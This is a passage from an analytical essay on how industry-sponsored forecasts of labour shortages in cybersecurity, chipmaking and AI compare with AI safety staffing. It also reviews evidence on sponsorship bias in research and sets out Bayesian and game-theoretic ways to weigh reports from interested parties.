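| Staff at work | 1,000 | 950 |
| Staff that managers say they need | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Workforce gap | 600 | 650 |
| Funded posts with nobody in them | 90 | 40 |
| Funded posts open for more than six months | 30 | 10 |

The gap grows even though jobs have become harder to find. Something similar seems to have happened in 2024. The share of respondents whose organisations had cut security budgets rose from 30 to 37 per cent, but the gap widened by about 760,000. The workforce stopped growing and stayed about the same size, so almost all of the increase must have come from a higher estimate of need.

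ISC2 said it dropped the figure because respondents in 2024 and 2025 considered critical skills a more important need than extra people. In 2025, 34 per cent of its 16,029 respondents said they had the right number of staff, up from 30 per cent, but 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 per cent. The most common needs were in AI and cloud security.

Lack of money was about as common a cause of these needs as lack of candidates. Thirty per cent of respondents said their organisations could not find people with the right skills, 29 per cent said they did not have the budget to hire enough people, and 10 per cent said they could find the right people but could not afford them. In the previous year 39 per cent of the organisations had frozen hiring and 24 per cent had laid off security staff. One respondent in five had received no pay rise, and 28 per cent had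 considered changing careers because of the job market. These figures fit poorly with a profession-wide shortage in the strict sense, though some specialities may still be short of people.

ISC2 gave up a well-known figure when it dropped its estimate of the workforce gap, which makes the decision more credible. But a shortage of skills is at least as good an argument for buying ISC2's certificates as a shortage of people. SANS, which sells security courses, also announced in 2025 that the real problem was skills, citing the 52 per cent of cybersecurity leaders who said so in its survey.

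### RAND's forecast and CyberSeek's ratio

Researchers who were more independent had studied the same profession a decade earlier. For *Hackers Wanted* (2014), Martin Libicki, David Senty and Julia Pollak of RAND reviewed the literature and interviewed managers and educators. They accepted that demand was strong, but recommended relying on higher pay, more places on courses and existing government programmes. They argued that drastic new measures would take five to ten years to produce experienced staff, and that better technology might by then have reduced the need for them.

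In 2014 RAND thought that concern might fade in five to ten years, between 2019 and 2024. That was wrong, since the workforce was still growing by 8.7 per cent a year in 2023. RAND also warned, correctly, about the danger of bad timing. Someone who started five years of training in 2019 would have looked for work in 2024, when more than a third of employers had frozen hiring.

CyberSeek, a website with US government support, measures demand from job adverts instead of managers' opinions. CompTIA, which sells certificates, and Lightcast, which sells data on job adverts, help to run it. Its ratio compares the number of people working in security with the number of openings employers advertise over a year. Adverts are closer to real demand than stated needs are, but the ratio sets a year of adverts against the workforce at one moment. If an occupation has 1,000 workers and employers place 500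 adverts a year, there are only two workers per opening, which sounds alarming. But if each post takes two months to fill, only about 83 are open at any one time.

### How the chip industry arrived at 67,000

In 2022 the US government committed nearly $53 billion to domestic chip production through the CHIPS and Science Act. *Chipping Away* (2023), which the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics, forecast that employment in the industry would grow from 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030 and warned that 67,000 of the new jobs could go unfilled. The association, whose members earn almost all of the American industry's revenue, used the forecast to ask for more support for training and easier immigration for foreign graduates.

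Oxford Economics compared the number of job openings each year across the American economy with the number of suitable graduates. It then assumed that chip companies would leave the same share of their jobs unfilled as other employers.

| | Technicians | Engineers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings a year for people with relevant training | 69,409 | 67,455 | 139,502 |
| Graduates a year who would take them | 55,762 | 40,813 | 85,259 |
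| Gap | 20% | 39% | 39% |
| Hires chip companies need, 2023–2030 | 134,300 | 69,000 | 34,500 |
| Posts unfilled | 26,400 | 27,300 | 13,400 |

The total of 67,100 is 28 per cent of all 237,800 technical hires, most of which would replace people who leave. But the association presented it as 58 per cent of new jobs, or 80 per cent of new technical jobs. Those percentages are correct only if companies replace everyone who leaves and all the jobs they fail to fill are new ones.

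The figure for technicians also leaves out much of the supply, because it counts only people who finish a certificate or degree. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, report that 82 per cent of technician jobs at chip plants required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. Oxford Economics called its assumption of one graduate per opening imperfect, partly for this reason.

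The method it describes does not take pay into account. By its own figures, about 108,600 people a year earn relevant engineering degrees and stay in the country, and 38 per cent of them become engineers. The association estimated that about 3,900 more engineering graduates a year would almost close the chip industry's gap. Raising the share who become engineers from 38 to 41 per cent would provide enough people, if the extra engineers all joined chip companies. Higher salaries might well achieve this. Most engineering students who could work on chips choose better-paid fields such as AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026).

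### What has happened in the chip industry since

For the forecast to be right, employment had to grow by 4.2 per cent a year, or 13 per cent in three years. Official figures cover a slightly different industry, which includes other electronic components. AMTEC's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) reports that employment in that industry peaked at about 401,000 jobs in 2023. It had fallen to 367,500 by February 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing* (2026). The decline may not last, since the bureau's *All Employees, Computer and Electronic Product Manufacturing* (2026) records a small rise in the broader electronics industry between April and August.

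Falling employment alone does not disprove a shortage, since companies may have shrunk because they could not find staff. But companies short of staff would probably have hired every qualified person they could find, and in Arizona they did not. In 2023 the association praised a ten-day course for technicians in the Phoenix area, which had more than 3,000 people on its waiting list. Karsten and Koslosky report that more than 900 people have since completed it, but a sizeable share of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring.

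Wages also show little sign of a general shortage. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) summarises a working paper by the economists Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen. They compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with 752 that had other high-tech employers. The law raised chip employment in the first group by 12.7 per cent, or about 15,000 jobs nationally, mostly in the five quarters after an early version passed the Senate in 2021. The economists found no evidence that it affected wages in the industry, so companies seem to have expanded quickly without paying more. County averages could still hide a rise for a small group of specialists, especially if many of the new staff were juniors on lower pay.

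The evidence of a shortage is better for experienced engineers. Karsten and Koslosky cite estimates that 5 per cent of engineering posts were vacant in 2022 and that chip manufacturers lacked about 7,000 engineers. Engineers from other industries typically need one or two years of extra training. In May 2025, Karsten and Koslosky's employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held a discussion with people from companies, trade groups and government. Participants were more worried about a shortage of people with advanced degrees, many of whom are foreign and need visas, than about a shortage of technicians. Some participants stood to benefit from easier immigration, but the greater concern about people with advanced degrees is plausible because their training takes so long.

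TechRadar's *'We just don't see that there's enough technical people in the pipeline'* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have temporarily brought workers from South Korea to the United States. Moving workers costs more than answering a survey, so it is better evidence that the companies have real difficulty hiring, though they might have sent experienced staff to start up new plants anyway. TechRadar also concludes that pay cannot be the problem, because typical pay is between $127,000 and $187,000. That does not follow, since an engineer who could earn $250,000 at an AI company has a good reason to turn down $187,000.

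### The forecast grows

Forecasts of the US chip industry's worker shortage have risen while its workforce has shrunk. McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* put the likely shortage in 2029 at between 59,000 and 146,000 workers. In 2026, McKinsey and the foundation of SEMI, a trade group, estimated a shortage of 127,000 to 157,000 by 2030. According to In Business Phoenix's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, they expect companies to need 189,000 additional workers between 2026 and 2030 and to fail to find between two-thirds and five-sixths of them.

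Their partner was a national training network that receives money from the NSF, the agency that forecast a shortage of scientists in the 1980s. The law gave the NSF $200 million to train chip workers until 2027, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the new study recommended continued funding. Nearly three-quarters of chip companies in the study said they had significant difficulty hiring engineers. The forecast of demand also depends on companies opening their plants on time, and Intel has already delayed its $28 billion project in Ohio.

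Reports from other bodies do not always provide a separate check. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) repeats the figures that Oxford Economics produced for the industry, which were 134,300 expected openings for technicians and 69,000 for engineers. Karsten and Koslosky do cite an estimate by a government agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which expected the industry to need only 70,000 more workers by 2032. The association had expected 115,000 new jobs by 2030.

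### AI workers

*Chipping Away* also contains a much larger forecast, that about 1 million American jobs for computer scientists could go unfilled between 2023 and 2030. It names AI as one of the industries competing for these workers.

By Oxford Economics' figures, about 155,600 people a year earn computing degrees and stay in the country, while employers have 139,500 openings a year for computing graduates. Nine in ten of these graduates would be enough to fill the openings. Oxford Economics finds a shortage because only 55 per cent take computing jobs, but it does not examine why the rest work elsewhere. Salzman and his colleagues had found that some computing graduates who worked in other fields could not get an IT job. Leaving such people out of the supply can make a surplus of graduates look like a shortage.

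Oxford Economics then applied the 39 per cent gap to all 2.6 million computing openings, including the majority that employers fill with people who have other degrees or none. If it had applied the gap only to jobs for computing graduates, the forecast would have been about 430,000 instead of 1 million.

CSET has tested claims about AI workers by looking at occupations separately. In *U.S. AI Workforce: Labor Market Dynamics* (2021), Diana Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky found that some parts of the AI workforce were more likely than others to have a gap between supply and demand. One would expect this variation if "AI worker" covers everyone from research scientists to people who sell AI products.

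Consultants and recruiters still publish figures for AI workers as a whole. In March 2025 the consultancy Bain & Company forecast that the United States could have more than 1.3 million AI jobs by 2027 but fewer than 645,000 people to fill them. It also reported that pay for AI skills had risen by 11 per cent a year since 2019. The pay figure is more useful than the forecast, provided the jobs have stayed similar. In 2026 the recruitment company ManpowerGroup reported that AI skills had become the hardest for employers to find. Both companies sell help with the problem they describe, and none of these claims concerns safety research.

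Other figures from 2026 point to weaker demand for some technical staff. By early July, American employers, including some technology companies, had announced almost 102,000 job cuts that they attributed to AI, according to data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited by the Los Angeles Times. A company can lay off ordinary programmers and still compete for a few AI researchers, so these cuts are better evidence against a general shortage of technical staff than against a shortage of AI researchers.

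### How the cases compare with AI safety

The three earlier American warnings belong in the same comparison.

| Warning | Sponsor | What the figure meant | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers, 1987 | NSF | 692,000 fewer degrees by 2010 than at past rates | Number of young people multiplied by a fixed share | No general shortage |
| IT workers, 1998 | ITAA | 346,000 unfilled posts | Survey with a 36% response rate | Tight market, then a bust |
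| Scientists and engineers, 2005 | National Academies | What the country needed, with no single count | Judgement of a committee | Shortages only in some specialities |
| Data analysts, 2011 | McKinsey | 140,000–190,000 fewer people than jobs by 2018 | Model of supply and demand | Fast growth in jobs, small rise in relative pay after 2021 |
| Chip workers, 2023 | Semiconductor Industry Association | 67,000 unfilled posts by 2030 | Graduates compared with openings | Fewer jobs by 2026, but experienced engineers hard to find |
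| Cybersecurity staff, 2024 | ISC2 | 4.8 million fewer people than respondents said they needed | Survey and estimate of the workforce | Sponsor dropped the figure in 2025 |
| AI workers, 2025 | Bain | At least 655,000 fewer people than jobs by 2027 | Forecast of jobs and workers | Too early to judge |

Data science is a poor guide to AI safety. It drew on a large supply of people with suitable degrees, and thousands of companies in every industry wanted to hire them. AI safety could also expand its junior staff by retraining software engineers and scientists. But it most lacks supervisors, and no master's course can train someone to be one in a year.

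The chip industry is a better match for AI safety, even though it employs about 300 times as many people as McAleese counted in AI safety. Its growth depends on a few large employers and outside money, as AI safety's depends on a few companies and donors. Its juniors and seniors also face the same different prospects. Like a safety fellowship, the Phoenix course has a long waiting list and some graduates who cannot find work, while the plants still need engineers with years of experience. A funder could learn little about which group to train from a forecast that adds the two together.

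Cybersecurity resembles AI safety mainly in how people talk about need. A respondent who says a company requires twice as many security staff is describing an unmet need, and so was METR's Neev Parikh when he wished the field were ten times as large. RAND's warning about timing also applies to AI safety, because a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, when AI may do much of the work that juniors do now.

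## How much does a sponsor's interest change what a study finds?

Interested parties issued most of the warnings about shortages of scientists, programmers and chip workers, and several of those warnings proved wrong or exaggerated. But forecasters with no stake also made large errors, so these cases cannot show how much the interest mattered. Measuring that requires comparing many sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same question. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for drugs, where funding from the manufacturer makes a favourable conclusion about a third more likely. The effect seems to be larger in research that leaves more to the researchers' judgement, as shortage reports do.

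### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the sponsor's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). At that second ratio, if half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would have. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

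The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which drug.

These checks assess whether a trial answered its question properly, but they don't assess whether the company chose a question likely to favor its drug. A company can run a flawless trial against a placebo when doctors want to know whether the new drug works better than an old one. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug. The checks also examine one study at a time, so they cannot reveal a trial that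 the company never published. They do not cover the wording of the conclusions either, which agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors, to test whether companies get better results because they fund trials of better drugs. A drug still appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. ScienceBlog reports that Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

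Differences in the trials' recorded characteristics did not explain the gap. Selective publication was an important cause, and Oostrom thinks pre-registration (announcing a trial before its results exist) may help prevent it.

### Research that leaves more to judgement

Randomised trials give authors relatively little freedom. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 articles on industry funding in medicine and found much larger effects in some other kinds of study than in randomised trials. Its odds ratios compare the odds of a favourable result in funded and unfunded studies. The odds are the chance of getting a favourable result divided by the chance of not getting one. The last column of the table assumes that half of unfunded studies have a favourable result.

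| Type of study | Odds ratio | Funded studies with a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| Analyses that combine earlier meta-analyses | 1.37 | 58% |
| Studies of a drug's costs and benefits | 2.09 | 68% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| All types | 1.39 | 58% |

The overall figure is close to the figure for trials because the method gives more weight to precise estimates. The figure for observational studies is so far from the rest that its exact size deserves little trust. It makes sense that trials show the smallest effect, since researchers usually have to register them and follow an accepted protocol. By contrast, someone estimating a drug's value can change the answer by adjusting a few assumptions.

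Reviews of existing evidence can leave even more room for a sponsor's interest to affect the conclusion. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Very few of the reviewers worked systematically, so most were free to choose which studies to discuss. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with links to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

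The figure of 88 is almost certainly an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of probabilities, at most one of the reviews without industry links could have found no harm. If 15 per cent of those reviews found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that 94 per cent of the industry-linked ones did. That is about six times the share, which is still a very large difference. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding.

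Food research shows a similar pattern to tobacco research, which may be an extreme case. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the research. Among studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

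A shortage report is more like a review or a cost study than like a drug trial. Its authors decide who counts as qualified and how fast to assume demand will grow, and they seldom commit to a method in advance. A sponsor's interest could therefore have a much larger effect than the Cochrane figure.

### Central bankers and their own policy

Economics is a closer parallel, because economists often have to estimate things they cannot observe directly. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Many of the economists who study its effects work for central banks.

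*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. All the central-bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on economic output, but only half of the academic papers did. On average, bond purchases worth 1 per cent of GDP raised output by 0.24 per cent at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers put the effect about 0.15 percentage points higher than papers by academics. The central bankers also used more positive language in their abstracts.

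Career incentives may explain part of the difference. Central bankers who reported larger effects on output later had better careers. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with rising about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38 per cent said managers always reviewed papers before release, and another 21 per cent said they often did.

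Researchers at the German Bundesbank, whose leaders had criticised QE, found smaller effects on output than academics did. The evidence is statistically weak, but it suggests that economists may lean towards their employer's view rather than simply favour QE.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, repeated the analysis with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. One method reduced the gap between central bankers' and academics' estimates of the peak effect on output from about 0.16 percentage points to between 0.04 and 0.06. In most versions, they could no longer rule out that the two groups reported effects of the same size. The findings about language and careers held up. Weale and Wieladek disclosed their own interest, which was that they had published one of the 54 studies while working at the Bank of England.

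In a reply with the same main title, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) argued against playing down the extreme estimates, many of which came from much-cited papers in respectable journals. Leading central bankers had quoted several of them in speeches. In the reply's new analysis, central bankers' estimates were higher than academics' across the whole range, though most differences were not statistically significant. By then three of the four authors worked for a central bank or sat on the board of one, which makes their criticism of central-bank research more credible.

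The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. The typical central banker's estimate may differ little from the typical academic's, while a few central bankers produce very high ones. If politicians and journalists mostly repeat the highest figures, those few papers can still mislead the public. Sponsored reports of a talent shortage could mislead the public in the same way, even if most of them were sound.

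### How an interest can shape a shortage report

A sponsor can influence a study without anyone inventing data. The Cochrane reviewers think sponsors can affect how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, and select and describe the results they report (Medical Xpress, 2017).

Suppose a training charity commissions a study of a field with 1,000 staff. Employers there have 60 funded vacancies, 20 of which have been open for more than six months at competitive pay. In the strict sense, the field is short of about 20 people. The table shows how the charity could reach a much more alarming figure.

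| Choice | What the charity does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks how many researchers employers lack, not whether they lack supervisors or money | The answer can only be about researchers |
| Definition | Counts every vacancy, including one advertised last week | 60 people missing |
| Sample | Surveys fast-growing employers with half the field's staff and 45 of its vacancies, then doubles the number | 90 people missing |
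| Comparison | Sets the 90 against the 30 people who finish its own course each year | Three vacancies per graduate |
| Publication | Repeats the survey every year but publishes it only when the number rises | Readers never learn of a fall |
| Description | Calls the vacancies a "critical shortage" in its press release | Readers assume that nobody can fill them |

The figure has grown from 20 to 90, although everyone who answered the survey told the truth. The charity could also defend most of these choices. Fast-growing employers know the most about hiring, for example, and the charity has better data on its own graduates than on anyone else.

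The choice of question is the hardest of these to notice, because readers don't see the questions nobody asked. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that, of the research projects the food industry sponsored on causes of poor health, 40 per cent were about lack of exercise and only 10 per cent were about highly processed food. Each project could have been sound, but together they would draw attention away from the sponsors' products. If training bodies pay for most studies of a field's staffing, readers may hear much more about shortages of trainees than shortages of managers.

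### How readers respond to a declared interest

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to about 500 specialists in internal medicine. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. According to MDedge, the 269 doctors who replied were 32 per cent less likely to prescribe a drug if the summary named a company than if it named no funder, and half as likely as if it named the NIH.

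The doctors marked down rigorous company trials about as heavily as poor ones, although a rigorous trial leaves less room for bias. They may have been more suspicious than they would be at work. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that they knew what the researchers were studying and that the trials were invented.

Later experiments did not find such a strong reaction. Dutch psychiatrists in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* judged a trial of a fictitious drug about equally reliable whether or not they learned that a company had funded it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, an experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect. Declaring an interest evidently does not ensure that readers will correct for it.

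Barrios and colleagues studied the same question in economics by asking economists and 1,500 members of the American public how much they trusted a finding, then telling them about an author's conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28 per cent on average. It fell by 37 per cent when a company had paid the author $10,000 in consulting fees and by 44 per cent when it had paid $1 million, so the amount made fairly little difference. Control over the research mattered more. Trust fell by 52 per cent if a company that supplied the data could review the paper before publication, but rose by 12 per cent if the company had given up that right.

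A fall in trust understates how much less a conflicted paper is worth, because readers already suspect that some authors have conflicts. Barrios and colleagues show this with the QE studies. On their assumptions, a significant result by an academic raises the probability that QE works from 50 to 94 per cent, while one by a central banker raises it only to 63 per cent. About 60 per cent of the papers have central-bank authors, so a reader who doesn't know who wrote a paper should settle on about 76 per cent (0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 94). Learning that the author is a central banker should cut this to 63 per cent, a fall of 16 per cent. But the paper is worth 33 per cent less than an academic's, because 63 is 33 per cent below 94. In general, if *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict:

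*discount* = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

About 39 per cent of recent papers in the American Economic Review had a potential conflict of interest. With that share and the average fall in trust of 28 per cent, the formula gives a discount of 39 per cent.

This number is less exact than it looks. Writers for ProMarket have questioned the assumptions behind it, especially the expected share of conflicted papers. The discount would be 30 per cent if readers expected conflicts in 10 per cent of papers, and 66 per cent if they expected them in 80 per cent. Barrios and colleagues also converted respondents' verbal answers into percentages. They counted "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20 per cent and "seriously" less as 50 per cent, but an AI model they used for the conversion gave 50 and 75 per cent. The ranking of the conflicts is therefore more reliable than the size of any discount.

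Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own speciality. When a paper on supermarket mergers was by someone who had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company, specialists in industrial competition trusted it 23 per cent less and financial economists 39 per cent less. When a trading firm had paid an author $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists trusted the paper 15 per cent less and competition specialists 36 per cent less. AI safety researchers may be similarly lenient towards reports from organisations they know well.

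### Is the difference bias?

Sponsored studies can reach favourable conclusions more often even when none of them is biased, because sponsors choose when to pay for a study. Suppose three out of ten occupations have a real shortage. Trade associations for those three occupations commission reports because their members complain, and so do associations for two of the others. Independent economists study all ten. If everyone reports the truth, three of the five sponsored reports, or 60 per cent, will find a shortage, compared with 30 per cent of the independent ones. A reader who compared these percentages would wrongly conclude that sponsorship had doubled the rate at which studies find shortages.

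Employees can also choose an employer whose views they already share. Fabo and colleagues suggest that economists who believe in government intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, while sceptics stay at universities. If so, pay and promotion would explain less of the gap than the study's career data imply.

Authors without a sponsor have interests too. Academics need to publish, and significant results are easier to publish. A labour economist who has argued for years that shortages are a myth would be embarrassed to find one. Some interests are financial but unrelated to who paid for the study. Barrios and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Luigi Zingales, one of the co-authors, that economists who had served on a company's board were four times as likely as others to reject the claim that chief executives are typically overpaid. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues,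 only 2 per cent of economists thought that academic economists disclosed their conflicts of interest properly.

The gap between sponsored and unsponsored studies therefore doesn't show how far either group is from the truth. If academics were too sceptical of QE, central bankers could have given the better estimates. Drug researchers can partly solve this problem by retesting the same drugs under other sponsors, but labour market researchers can't repeat the same conditions.

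Barrios and colleagues found only two studies that used published work to measure the effect of conflicts of interest in economics. One was the study of QE. The other, by Asatryan and colleagues, found that estimates of how much government spending stimulates the economy were 33 per cent larger in government-financed research. Neither was about labour shortages, so applying either figure to a shortage report would be a guess.

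The effect of sponsorship would be harder to measure in shortage reports than in drug trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare their funding, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. Shortage reports use different definitions, cover different years and do not always name their funders. A fair test would match sponsored and independent reports on the same occupation and period, and apply one definition of a shortage to all of them. If half of the independent reports found a shortage and the sponsor effect were as large as in the Cochrane review, researchers would need about 130 reports of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the effect were as large as in observational drug studies, they would need about 15 of each.

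## How should a reader weigh a report from an interested party?

An organisation's interest in a result can change what its study finds without making the conclusion false, so readers have to decide how much of it to believe. They can ask how likely the same organisation would have been to report a shortage if there were none. This works better than ignoring all reports from interested parties or judging a report only by its content, as some people do.

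### Two simple rules

A reader who ignores interested parties avoids their exaggerations but also misses facts that only they have. For example, only employers know how many candidates turned down their offers. The ITAA wanted more programmers and ran a poor survey, but it was right that companies were struggling to hire in 1998. The reader would also have to ignore an employers' association that said its members had no trouble hiring, even though it would have little reason to make that up.

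A reader can judge a mathematical proof by its content alone, because an argument is no worse because of who makes it and the reader can check every step. This works badly for a labour-market report, where the reader sees only the analysis that the authors chose to publish.

A trade association might have five equally respectable ways to measure a shortage. If there is no shortage, and each method has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly showing one, the chance that at least one method does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The association could then publish only that analysis. Its report could be identical to one by an economist who ran a single analysis, but it would deserve much less trust.

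### Weighing reports by probability

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much less. The reader starts with a probability that there is a shortage, then estimates how likely the source would be to report one if it existed and if it did not. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which shows how far the report should move the reader:

*odds after the report* = *odds before* × *likelihood ratio*

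Suppose a reader thinks a shortage is as likely as not, odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that a disinterested source would report a shortage with probability 0.8 if there is one and 0.2 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so its report of a shortage would raise the odds to 4 to 1 and the probability to 80 per cent. If an interested source would report a shortage with probability 0.95 if there is one and 0.7 if there isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.36, and its report would raise the probability to 58 per cent. Five such reports, if independent of each other, would be about as convincing as one from the disinterested source.

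The report from the association that chose among five analyses is little better as evidence. If each analysis has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shortage, at least one is almost certain to detect it. The likelihood ratio is about 1 ÷ 0.67, or 1.5, so the report raises the probability of a shortage to 60 per cent. A report from the economist who ran only one of those analyses would have raised it to 80 per cent.

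The interested source is much more persuasive when it reports that there is no shortage. It would report this with probability 0.05 if there were a shortage and 0.3 if there were not. The likelihood ratio is one-sixth, so the probability of a shortage falls from 50 to 14 per cent. The same report from the disinterested source would lower it only to 20 per cent, which is why a statement against interest deserves special attention.

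A biased adviser can therefore be worth consulting. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) applied this idea to political advice. A donor might, for example, pay for a training course and stop only if the probability of a shortage fell below 15 per cent. The disinterested source could not change the donor's decision, because its report would leave the probability at either 80 or 20 per cent. A report of no shortage from the interested source could change the decision, though that source would make such a report only 17.5 per cent of the time.

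Readers have to know what the interest is, however, and many organisations have several. ISC2's decision to drop its workforce gap estimate went against one of its interests but served another. An organisation may also concede a small point to seem honest about a large one. An employers' group that admits there are plenty of clerks may hope that readers will then believe its claim of a shortage of engineers.

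### One report or two?

If a second interested party with the same habits investigates independently and also reports a shortage, the reader can multiply the two likelihood ratios to get 1.84, which raises the probability of a shortage to 65 per cent. If the second organisation only repeats the first, the probability stays at 58 per cent. If there is an even chance that it copied, the probability is 61 per cent.

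Copying is easy to miss when the organisation that copies has a better reputation than its source, as when the National Academies repeated Oxford Economics' figures for the chip industry. Two organisations can also make the same error without copying. If they interview the same frustrated employers, their reports will agree whether or not those employers are typical.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources have opposite interests. Suppose a trade union wants readers to believe there is no shortage, and is as biased in that direction as the trade association is in the other. Each case in the table starts from a probability of 50 per cent, with no copying between sources unless stated otherwise.

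| What the reader learns | Probability of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Disinterested source reports a shortage | 80% |
| Disinterested source reports none | 20% |
| Association reports a shortage | 58% |
| Association reports none | 14% |
| Two associations report a shortage | 65% |
| Second association copies the first | 58% |
| Association reports a shortage, union reports none | 50% |
| Association and union both report a shortage | 89% |

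When each side reports what suits it, the two reports cancel out and the reader is back at 50 per cent.

### Claims that readers can check

So far we have treated the source's habits as fixed, but economists also study how a source behaves when it expects readers to be suspicious. In one group of models, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, a source can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. This assumption fits reasonably well when readers can check the source's claims.

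In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between interested parties may not be needed to bring out all the relevant facts if the reader is well informed and thinks carefully about what each party wants.

A made-up case shows why. An association has surveyed ten funded posts and knows how many have been open for more than six months. Every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and the association wants readers to believe the number is as high as possible. It can either publish the true number or keep quiet.

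1. If readers took silence to mean nothing, they would guess the average, which is 5. An association with 6 or more would therefore publish.
2. Readers who understand this know that silence means 5 or fewer, and guess 2.5. An association with 3, 4 or 5 would now publish too.
3. Silence then means 2 or fewer, so readers guess 1, and an association with 2 publishes.
4. Silence now means 0 or 1, so an association with 1 publishes as well.

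Only an association with no such posts has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can take silence to mean zero.

The argument assumes readers know that the association has the figures, that it could easily publish them, and which results would serve its interests. If there is an even chance that it never ran the survey, an association that found 0 to 4 long-standing vacancies can stay silent, and readers can't tell it from one that has no data. Readers who hear nothing should then estimate about 4. Readers who don't consider what silence implies will keep their estimate of 5, whatever the association is hiding.

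Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can help such readers if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that competition alone is not generally enough. Suppose a union has the same records as the association and wants readers to believe in a low number. The association will publish the true number if it is 8, and the union will publish it if it is 2. Either way, readers learn the truth without reasoning about motives.

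This protection disappears when every party wants the same answer. If employers, training providers and recruiters all gain from belief in a shortage, none of them will publish the 2, and adding ten more organisations like them won't help. The union's opposing interest doesn't help either if it can't get the records. Readers can then only ask what figures the parties must have and why they haven't published them.

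In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico studied legal cases in which a person's past behavior affects how much it costs to produce evidence. His model suggests testing claims of a shortage by asking for evidence that is easy to supply if the claim is true and difficult or expensive to supply if it is false. An employer that has made ten competitive offers and had them all refused can show the letters. One that has not would have to forge them or make real offers that candidates might accept.

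### Claims that they cannot check

An employer's statement that it "badly needs" engineers is harder to test because nobody can prove it false. Economists call this cheap talk. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a source can reveal everything it knows if it wants the same outcome as the reader, but the reader can learn nothing from it if their interests are directly opposed.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a source whose interests partly match the reader's will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The number of ranges depends on how much the source would like to exaggerate.

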